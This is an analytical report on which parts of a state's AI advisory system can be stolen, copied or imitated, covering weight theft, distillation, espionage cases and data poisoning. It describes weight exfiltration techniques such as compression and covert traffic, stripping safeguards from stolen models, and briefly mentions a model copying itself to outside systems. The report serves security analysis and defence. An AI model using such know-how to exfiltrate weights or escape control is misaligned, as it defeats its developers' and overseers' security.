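# Which Parts of a State's AI Advisory System Can Be Stolen or Copied

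## What is a state's AI advisory system made of?

An AI advisory system is an AI model together with the data, software, staff, procedures and trust that let it inform a leader's decisions. Governments already run early versions. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), and that year it used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no human took part in the writing. The US military has run Claude, a leading commercial model from Anthropic, on its classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. CETaS (2024), a British security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, calls what such systems produce "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning insights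 that come partly or wholly from machine learning or generative AI.

A state's advisory edge is how much better its decisions are than a rival's because of its advisory system. The model at the centre of that system is a file, so a thief can copy it. How much the thief would gain depends on how much of the edge comes from the model rather than the rest of the system. This would also be true of future advisers that outperform every human strategist, because they too would be files and would still need current news. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, imagined an AI adviser at the US National Security Council during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and added that the effects might be larger if Washington knew its adversaries had similar technology.

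### One question, from Monday to Thursday

Suppose a head of government asks whether a neighbouring state will mobilise its army this month. *SmartBook* (2023), a paper on automated situation reports for intelligence analysts, gives nearly the same example, in which an analyst needs the latest intelligence reports, satellite imagery and open sources to tell whether Russia is positioning forces against Ukraine. A model on its own has none of these sources.

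The question must also reach the model. Someone in the leader's office passes it to an assessment staff with the right clearances. They work on a network that security officers have approved, using software connected to the relevant databases. These permissions, connections, approvals and routines make up the system's *institutional integration*. Gaps in it are easy to overlook. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) notes that analysts sometimes leave relevant data out of an assessment because they do not know the source exists.

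Integration also takes time. The Pentagon began to phase out Claude in early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosts the model on secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But staff would also have to undo the model's connections one by one, and any replacement would have to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

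The *scaffolding* is the software around the model. It consists of prompts, search tools, stored memory and the procedure for combining answers. It takes a question too vague for a database search, such as "Will they mobilise?", and breaks it into steps. For this question it might search separately for reservist call-ups, cancelled leave, railway traffic and fuel deliveries, run the model several times over the results, and average the estimates. Software of this kind already does much of the routine work on public sources. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), AI agents can choose their own tools, write targeted collection queries, extract names and places from raw text, and draft preliminary reports.

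The reading and inference happen in the model. A model consists of its *weights*, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run it. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. The weights encode much that is relevant to the question, such as how armies have mobilised before and what tended to happen in the weeks beforehand. They contain nothing about this week, because training ended earlier.

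The system gets this week's news through *intelligence feeds*, which continuously supply newly collected secret information. In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes intelligence as leaders delegating their "senses and sense-making" to a service that recruits sources, photographs missile sites from above and intercepts messages. Unlike a feed, an archive of last year's reports on the same army provides only background and can't help with Tuesday's trains.

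A feed also has a history that a reader of its reports cannot see. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA, stresses in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that officers who run human sources build and test each source's reliability over time. Mulligan expects such sources to gain value as AI makes technical collection cheap and fabrication easy.

Even an excellent data feed may not settle the question. Balakrishnan and colleagues name two main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events with AI: data is scarce and inconsistent, and individual decision-makers can have impulsive or opportunistic intentions that are hard to deduce even from high-quality classified intelligence. If the neighbour's president has not yet decided, a spy has no decision to report. This limits how much advantage a state can gain from its advisory system, even if it has the better model.

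*Government data* is what a state collects by governing rather than by spying, including customs records, sanctions files, diplomats' cables and its own military plans. The plans matter here because the neighbour may mobilise in response to an exercise that the leader has already approved for the twentieth. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes models that draw on data from each US agency, with the State and Treasury Departments as examples. Much of the raw data is poorly organised. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that researchers have historically gathered conflict data unsystematically, and they expect better data infrastructure, rather than more AI research, to resolve many of the technical obstacles.

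By Wednesday there is a draft that estimates a 30 per cent chance of mobilisation. *Trained staff* then check its evidence and reasoning. An analyst may notice that two reports of fuel deliveries came from the same source, or that the model treats every spring exercise as a prelude to war. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described a similar division of labour in the speech that Defense One covered. He said AI "coworkers" will help draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and flag trends, while analysts do the thinking. Ellis also expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, so the division of work between analysts and AI will change.

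Much of what these analysts contribute is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Scientific American reported that operators who spent months with Claude learned by trial and error which prompts went badly and which outputs needed a second look. Analysts could write down some of the rest but usually don't. An article in The Cipher Brief points out that the alternative hypotheses and source biases an analyst considered "do not travel with the document". It recommends AI tools that record every step in a searchable log. Such a log would help colleagues, but it would also make part of the analysts' knowledge possible to steal.

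On Thursday the leader reads "30 per cent" and has to decide whether to recall troops from leave. How useful the number is depends on *calibrated trust*, which means relying on an adviser as much as its record justifies and knowing on which questions it is weak. A leader with calibrated trust would want to know whether events that the system gave a 30 per cent chance in the past happened about three times in ten. Researchers who study analysts as well as leaders use the term, for instance in PNNL's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from a US national laboratory. British decision-makers still seem some way from having this kind of trust. The trade association techUK (2024), summarising CETaS research, reports that their technical knowledge of AI varied greatly, and that they trusted AI-enriched intelligence more when sources without AI corroborated it. A leader's trust in the system therefore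 depends partly on sources outside it.

### Stealing, copying and imitating

People tend to use "stealing AI" to describe three different things a rival might do. Stealing means taking something without the owner's consent. Copying means getting a working duplicate. Imitating means building something that performs similarly, regardless of how it works inside.

A spy who smuggles out a model's weights and runs them at home has both stolen and copied the model, though the owner still has the original. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has copied it without stealing it. A spy who takes the scaffolding without any of the databases it searches has stolen something but has no working copy. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers so that it acquires similar abilities. This is imitation, because the weights never leave the owner's computers. Whether it is also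 stealing depends on what the owner agreed to.

Some parts can be imitated but not duplicated, such as a prime minister's four years of experience with a particular system. A rival leader can imitate that experience by spending four years with a similar system.

### Who gains when an invention is easy to imitate

Economists studied a version of this problem in business long before model weights were a concern. In a 1986 paper, "Profiting from Technological Innovation", David Teece asked why firms that pioneer a product so often lose the profits to followers. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, opens with the British firm EMI. Research by its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield led to the CAT scanner, which Teece ranks as the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. Within six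 years it had lost its market lead, and by the eighth it had left the business to later entrants.

Teece argues that an invention earns money only in combination with other things, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support, which he calls complementary assets. If patents or secrecy protect the invention well, the inventor has time to acquire these assets, but if it is easy to imitate, the gains go to whoever holds them. Ease of imitation depends partly on the form of the knowledge. Codified knowledge is easy to pass on and therefore more exposed to espionage, while tacit knowledge is hard to transfer unless the people who have it can demonstrate it.

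Model weights are about as codified as knowledge gets, so the argument applies to them too. If rivals can easily get the model, the advantage should go to the state with the better *complements*, which are the things that make the model more valuable. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, drew a similar conclusion about AI in business. Since much deep-learning software is open source, it is especially valuable to assemble complements such as large quantities of high-quality data.

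In an invented example, a state with an old model and no secret feed gets 60 per cent of its calls right. Adding either the feed or a new model raises that to 65 per cent, and adding both raises it to 80. The feed is a complement to the new model, because the model adds 15 points with the feed and only 5 without it. A state with both has a 20-point edge over a rival with neither. If the rival steals the new model, it rises to 65 per cent and the edge falls to 15 points. Those 15 points are the residual edge, the part of an advisory edge that remains after a rival obtains the same model.

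The result reverses if the new model could reach 78 per cent from public sources alone, because the theft would then wipe out 18 of the 20 points. Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*. They expect competition between states to depend increasingly on the capability and cost of their leading models, which will combine satellite imagery, phone-location traces, social media and documents into one system that anyone with access can query. They call those inputs "abundant", which makes the model the scarce part.

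Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) take the opposite view in *Prediction and Judgment*. They split a decision into four components, which Georgia Tech summarises as data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and clear judgment, but they warn that both may be missing in war. In the mobilisation example, the weights and scaffolding produce predictions, the feeds and the government's records supply data, and the staff and the leader exercise judgment. Institutional integration connects the four components but is not one of them.

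Teece's theory fits states imperfectly. It sorts complementary assets by how closely they and the invention depend on each other. Generic assets need no tailoring to the invention, like the ordinary factory equipment that makes running shoes. Specialised assets involve a one-way dependence between the asset and the invention, and cospecialised assets a mutual one, like that between Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops equipped for it. In business, generic assets matter least because they are nearly always available. A source inside the neighbour's defence ministry is generic, since the reports would be just as useful to a different model, but a state cannot buy one on a market. An analyst's feel for the mistakes of one particular model is specialised, and loses much of its value when the model is replaced.

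### Three tests

To judge what a thief would get from each part, it helps to ask the same questions of all of them.

- Is it a file? If so, it can leave on a drive or over a network, and the thief's copy is as good as the original.
- Does it stay useful after the day of the theft? Weights go on working. A report that trains left a depot on Tuesday is worth little a fortnight later.
- Does it work outside its owner's surroundings? A program that searches a ministry's database does nothing for someone who cannot reach the database.

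The three tests cover only stealing and copying. Rivals may still be able to imitate a part that fails all three, so a "no" on every test in the table below does not guarantee a lasting lead. The scores are a first guess based on the nature of each part, and do not yet account for evidence about actual thefts or how fast each part loses its value.

| Part | Is it a file? | Useful after the day of the theft? | Works outside its owner's surroundings? |
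|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Yes, until better models overtake it | Yes, on suitable computers |
| Scaffolding | Yes | Yes, while the tools it relies on stay in use | Partly: it needs data to search |
| Intelligence feeds | Past reports are; the continuing supply is not | Briefly, for most reports | Partly: a thief can read the reports but cannot direct the source |
| Government data | Mostly | Yes, though it ages | Partly: some records make sense only to the officials who keep them |
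| Institutional integration | No, apart from written rules | Hardly: approvals and routines stay behind | No |
| Trained staff | No, apart from manuals and logs | Yes, if a rival recruits the person | Partly: one analyst can move, a whole team rarely does |
| Leader's calibrated trust | No | No: there is nothing to carry away | No: it comes from one leader's experience of one system |

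## How could a rival take or imitate the model?

A rival has four ways to get something like another state's model. Its spies can steal the weights and run a copy. Its companies can distil the model into an approximation. It can steal the developers' know-how, or hire the people who have it, and train its own model. Or it can download the best open-weight model, which is free and legal but less advanced than the leading developers' models.

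### Stealing the weights

The weights are the most valuable part to steal because they contain the results of everything that went into training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid. The thief would still need computers to run the model, as well as its architecture, which is the design of the network that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture hard to protect because an engineer can memorize it and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

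A company with millions of customers needs large data centres to run a model, but a leader's office asks far fewer questions, so even a state short of advanced chips could probably run a stolen adviser. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities*. If the developer had trained the model to refuse some kinds of military planning, the stolen copy might no longer refuse them.

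The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND reasoned that this makes theft easier to notice or prevent. But a pocket-sized drive holds several terabytes, so size does little to stop an insider who can reach the file. An intruder who controls a server could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary network traffic. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that companies that run models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres.

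A thief could compress the model so that the file is smaller and quicker to remove. Developers already compress models to run them cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work straight away, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small open-weight model about sixteenfold, and after repair its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was 1.6 per cent lower. They estimate that such compression could cut the time needed to remove a leading model from months to days. The estimate comes from a simple mathematical model of an attack, and the models they compressed and repaired had at most 7 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model, though their results suggest that larger models compress even better.

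Speed matters to the thief because each extra day is another chance to get caught. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection per day, so a theft that lasts *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 per cent, a thief who needs 100 days succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. With sixteenfold compression, the theft takes just over six days and the chance of success rises to 94 per cent.

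Defenders can also slow the theft by checking the model's answers before they leave the servers. The question, the weights and the random numbers that help pick each word almost entirely determine an answer. In a method from Rinberg and colleagues, a trusted second computer repeats the calculation and flags words that the model was unlikely to produce, which leaves an intruder little room to hide data. They tested this on open-weight models with up to 30 billion weights. They estimate that covertly removing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

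If both results held for the same model, sixteenfold compression would cut those 200 days to about 13. The defender would still have almost two weeks to notice the intruder, rather than a few hours. However, the check covers only this one route and would not stop someone from carrying the model out on a drive.

### How much security would be enough?

RAND's 2024 study also introduced a scale of five security levels, which specialists still use. Each level describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

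- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.
- Level 4 stops most standard operations by the world's most capable cyber services.
- Level 5 could plausibly stop most of those services' top-priority operations.

An AI adviser to a foreign leader would be a top-priority target for any major intelligence service, so the state that owns it would need security level 5. A task force of engineers and security strategists wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft of the requirements. It is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

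Their design keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, in "weight enclaves" that each sit within a single building and run only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that the weights could not get out over the network even if every other defence failed. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media, and two people must approve critical operations. A data limit that is safe for the full file may be too high if the weights can be compressed to a sixteenth of the size.

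Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this would have drawbacks and that some problems remain unsolved. Companies might no longer be able to train a model across several sites. They may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and today's AI chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. The draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems as an insider threat, but it leaves specific defences to later versions, a gap that would matter most for an adviser more capable than the people guarding it.

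A state's AI adviser is in one way easier to protect than a commercial product. RAND noted that most models must be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A model with a few hundred cleared users does not need to be available online. But the developer that trained it normally keeps a copy, and a thief will target whichever copy is less well protected.

Some experts would use threats to deter theft as well as security measures to prevent it. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to rank priorities for AI security. The group ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights eighth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, though a deterrence strategy is not something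 such a company would obviously sell.

### What have thieves taken so far?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. But RAND pointed to one clear case of a leading model leaking permanently, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and a second that arguably counts, a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the file came from someone the developer had given access to.

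A breach in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, came closer to theft by outsiders. Intruders first used the company's internal credentials, and later that month reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. The first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), specifies that the intruders gained access to unfinished model weights.

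The models involved in the Fireworks breaches were customers' unfinished ones, and the thieves do not seem to have been after weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed the first intrusion on a financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks linked the attack to a wider trade in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Attacks through a supplier are still relevant to governments, which also depend on suppliers, as the Pentagon did on Palantir to host Claude.

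In another October case, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk. The incident suggests that Anthropic guards its weights separately from its business systems, but it did not test the defences around the weights.

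Little is publicly known about how often states have tried to steal model weights, or whether they have succeeded. An owner may never notice that the file was copied. An intelligence service that had a rival's model would keep quiet, and a victim that discovered the theft might too.

### Learning from the model's answers

A rival can distil a model without breaking in, by training its own model on the first model's answers to a large number of questions. If the answers include the steps of reasoning, the rival can train on those too. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, but the practice is disputed when a company distils a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

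In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness". A billion tokens, the pieces of words that models process, come to roughly 750 million words. The agencies believe that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and greatly shortens their work. They say that the companies used resellers to get around regional restrictions, and that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions.

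| Company | Its models named by the agencies | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V3 | Claude 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, several GPT-4 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 | Late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Fable 5, GPT-3 to GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5, Grok Code Fast-1 | Since at least mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen family | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
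| MiniMax | M2 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, Gemini 1 to Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5.2 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

This is the agencies' assessment, and parts of it are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with the help of models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they date R1 to early 2025, and V3 came out a few weeks before it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but their entry on DeepSeek does not mention those versions.

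Moonshot has raised a similar objection about Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, accused the company of drawing on Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days must be a Guinness record. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) covered the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The dates make it implausible that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone, but they don't rule out a late round of training on those answers. They also have no bearing on whether Moonshot used the older Claude models on the agencies' list.

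In July, before the agencies published their more detailed account, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers also saw a lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

China's foreign ministry rejected the September advisory as "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, observed that the ministry had not disputed the specific allegations and that, as far as was publicly known, neither had the companies. It seems likely that Chinese companies have trained on American models'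 answers, since Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations, but how much they gained is far less certain.

Earlier research reviewed by Brown and colleagues found that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the original. One reason is that the imitator sees only the answers to the questions it asked. The skills that the agencies list for DeepSeek and Moonshot include software engineering, mathematics, legal work and writing. Neither list includes geopolitical forecasting or intelligence assessment. Better general reasoning would presumably help with these last two tasks, but a company that wants to sell coding tools has little reason to collect thousands of answers about military topics such as reservist call-ups.

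The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". This would follow if distillation were all the Chinese companies did. But a company that also does good research of its own can use distillation to catch up cheaply and spend the savings on trying to pull ahead.

### Does a classified network keep the model safe?

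Distillation requires answers from the model, and a rival cannot open an account on another state's classified network. The methods in the agencies' advisory therefore do not work against a model that runs only on such a network. The protection is weaker when the developer also sells the model to the public, as Anthropic does with Claude. A rival can then distil the public version and miss only what the government added, such as further training on secret reports.

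A spy could also steal a log of the classified model's past answers for a rival to train on. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. But the log of a small advisory system would provide little training data. A system that answers 100 questions a day produces 36,500 answers a year, whereas the agencies describe campaigns with millions of exchanges. The log would probably be more useful for what it revealed about the leader's worries.

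The model's weights can still be stolen from a classified network, because they are a file on a computer. Cutting the network off from the internet prevents the weights from leaking slowly through ordinary traffic, but it does not stop an administrator with a drive, a supplier who tampers with equipment before delivery, or a thief who targets the developer instead. A state that keeps its best adviser secret therefore blocks cheap imitation, which companies can carry out, but remains exposed to theft, which is more expensive and which intelligence services specialise in.

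### Taking the know-how

A rival that stole the know-how behind a model could go on building models of its own, whereas stolen weights are a single model that newer ones will overtake. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of weights, examines the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power to get the same result.

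Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of many employees, and an important idea may fit into one sentence. A limit on outgoing data, among the best protections for weights, would not stop such an idea from leaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which know-how could leak. The experts they consulted thought that many of those involving people, such as recruiting an employee as a source, were highly feasible even for weak attackers. Employees also reveal know-how by accident, in conversation or in conference talks. If Cathedral's agents did read Anthropic's internal messages, they had access to one of the places where know-how accumulates, though nothing in the public account indicates that they found any.

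The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is to divide up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. This slows research, because researchers work faster when they can talk to each other. At the highest levels of protection, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, and might need the government's help to vet them.

A rival can offer a researcher a job and may not need to steal anything. The researcher may have to leave every document behind but will still remember which approaches failed, and this alone can save the rival months of experiments.

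A rival that obtains only know-how must still collect data, acquire chips and train a model, so this route suits a state with plenty of computing power but outdated methods. Weights are more useful to a state with few chips, because the model has already been trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that experts who study the weights can also work out some of the techniques behind the model. China has a particular reason to want weights, because it has strong researchers but limited access to the most advanced chips.

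### Downloading an open-weight model

In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers. They are some months behind the strongest models on public sale, and further behind the models that leading American developers have built but not released. It is harder to say how far distilled models lag. K3 appeared two weeks after Fable, but that does not show that the two are close in ability, and outsiders cannot tell how much of K3's performance came from Claude's answers.

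An open-weight model has advantages for a government besides its price. The government can run the model on its own secure computers, train it further on secret files, and keep using it even if the developer objects. It would not face the kind of dispute that led the Pentagon to phase out Claude. It also does not need unusual expertise, since ordinary companies already build on such models. Greig reports that Notion, which makes office software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product until the October breaches.

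Free models also reduce what a state gains by stealing one, because it could download the best free model instead. In the earlier invented example, a state without secret feeds got 60 per cent of its calls right with an old model and 65 per cent with a stolen new one. If an open-weight model would already get it to 63 per cent, the theft adds only two percentage points. An intelligence service might then decide to use its best agents to steal something more useful.

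The weights would become worth an enormous effort to steal if one developer's unreleased model were a better strategist than any human while open-weight models were still worse than a good analyst. Even if the open-weight models were only some months behind, a rival relying on them would have a much worse adviser until they caught up. Waiting for a free equivalent would also be a gamble, because developers can decide not to publish their next weights, even though they cannot recall those already published.

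## Can intelligence feeds and government data be stolen too?

Spies have stolen both intelligence feeds and government data, in very large quantities. How long a theft stays useful depends on whether the thief took a stock or a flow. A *stock* is an existing collection, such as an archive of last year's reports, which a thief can copy once. A *flow* is a continuing supply, such as an intelligence feed. To get next week's reports, a thief needs continuing access to the satellites, intercepts and human sources that produce them, or to a network or person that passes them on.

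Boris Solomatin, who ran the KGB's Washington station in the 1960s, drew this distinction between two Americans who spied for Moscow. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames named Russians who were secretly working for the United States, which Solomatin called "a one-time event". John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, provided "ongoing intelligence", according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014).

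### A stock: the US personnel records

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps security clearance forms, which cover applicants' families, debts, drug use and mental health. In 2014 intruders copied the records of 21.5 million people. OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* breaks this down into 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and partners. The intruders also took the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former government employees. About 600,000 of these employees were not among the 21.5 million, so the two thefts affected about 22.1 million people in total.

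The intruders worked in stages, as the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) shows:

| When the intruders copied it | What they took |
|---|---|
| By spring 2014 | Technical documents about OPM's systems |
| July and August 2014 | Background-check records of 21.5 million people |
| December 2014 | Personnel files of 4.2 million people |
| Around 26 March 2015 | Fingerprints of 5.6 million people |

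OPM came close to stopping them. After a warning from outside, its staff watched one intruder for two months and expelled it on 27 May 2014. They did not know that another had logged in on 7 May with a contractor's credentials. In April 2015 a contractor on OPM's security team noticed suspicious traffic to a web address registered to "Steve Rogers", the civilian name of Captain America. The intruders had taken the last of the data almost three weeks earlier. OPM (2015) first put the number of people whose fingerprints were stolen at 1.1 million, then raised it to 5.6 million that September.

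Discovering the intrusion ended it but did not recover the data. The *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden as saying that there was "no fixing it" and that the records would remain a treasure trove for China until the people in them "age off". Congressional investigators linked the theft to hacker groups that private security firms tie to China, although their committee's chairman declined to name a country. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) adds that OPM kept such poor logs that nobody will ever know everything the intruders copied.

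AI has probably made this archive more useful than it was in 2015. OPM said at the time that thieves could do little with the fingerprints but that better technology might change this. The same is true of the text, because a model could read all 21.5 million files and list, for example, every clearance holder who had debts and relatives abroad. Stolen records lose value as people retire, but improvements in the thief's models may make them more useful.

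### A flow: the Walker spy ring

In October 1967 Walker walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with a *key list*, the settings that one of the Navy's encryption machines would use the following month. In January 1968 he delivered a list for the KW-7, the machine US forces used most widely. Later that month North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo*, which had a KW-7 on board, and apparently flew some of the ship's equipment to Moscow.

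The Navy knew it had lost the machine. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American armed services had always assumed the Soviets could not read their messages without the key lists, and they did not know Walker was selling those. The captured KW-7 was like a stolen AI model in that the Soviets could keep it for good but needed a continuing supply of something else, in this case key lists, to get much out of it.

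After Walker retired from the Navy in 1976, he kept the supply going with material from people he had recruited, first his friend Jerry Whitworth and later his brother and son. The ring lasted 17 years and seven months, until May 1985, but its access to new key lists probably ended when Whitworth left the Navy. USNI News dates his departure to October 1983, while *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) dates it to 1984.

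A KGB defector said that Walker's information had allowed the Soviets to decipher more than a million messages. Smith, a US Navy captain, thought that many of them were probably months old when the Soviets read them. Walker normally made only two deliveries a year, so the KGB received his material in small batches. Moscow could not have used messages that old to find a ship's current position. Smith believed that the greatest damage came from what the Soviet navy learned about its own technological inferiority and about the next generation of American weapons. Today a spy with a hidden connection to a network could send reports out within minutes, which would be far more useful to an AI adviser that depends on current information.

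One of the systems John Walker compromised carried all the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea, according to a thesis by Major Laura Heath whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*. The Navy's security did not catch him, and Heath concluded that its audits could not have detected illicit copying even in theory.

Walker's former wife, Barbara, told the FBI about him in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her thought she had been drinking and marked her information as not worth following up. A month later, a supervisor came across the report during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to the FBI office in Norfolk, Virginia. The FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, after he left 127 classified documents for the Soviets to collect. The arrests ended the supply, though the Soviets could still decipher any recorded messages for which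 they had the keys.

### Why a stolen feed is fragile

Unlike the owner of a stolen model, the owner of a feed can cut off a thief by changing passwords, keys or procedures. During the Second World War, the British worked out that Germany was reading their naval messages and stopped it by introducing a new cipher.

But the owner first has to notice the leak. The Germans never realised that the British were reading German naval messages in turn, in an operation known as Ultra. Smith found that the US Navy made the same kind of mistake. When Soviet ships kept turning up at the right time to watch American exercises, investigators usually blamed careless talk rather than the codes. In both navies, the organisation responsible for secure communications had reasons not to find fault with its own systems, and replacing the equipment would have been very expensive. An AI adviser might spot such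 a leak sooner by checking whether a rival keeps acting on information it should not have.

The thief also has to limit how it uses the information, because acting on it may reveal the theft. Britain did not let its commanders act on Ultra without a plausible cover story. Solomatin said Moscow told North Vietnam little of what it learned from Walker, and only in general terms, to avoid exposing him, but another KGB officer, Oleg Kalugin, said the North Vietnamese did benefit.

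A stolen feed also covers only what its owner chose to collect. Suppose that in the earlier mobilisation example the neighbouring state steals the feed about its own army. It would learn which railway yards the satellites photograph and perhaps which of its officials is passing on information. This would help it catch spies and hide trains, but it already knew its own plans. If it wanted to know about a third country, it could not redirect the satellites or ask the human sources a follow-up question.

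An owner who discovers the leak may also leave it open and add false reports. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes two hypothetical forces that both use AI to write intelligence assessments, and points out that one can poison the data the other relies on. A thief makes this easier by feeding its own system from a channel the rival controls. Solomatin worried about a trap when Walker first appeared, and accepted the key list as genuine only after comparing it with papers from another spy. An AI system would need similar checks, and these are hardest for the most valuable reports, which no other source can confirm. Poisoning also makes work for the owner, who must keep the false reports away from its own analysts and models.

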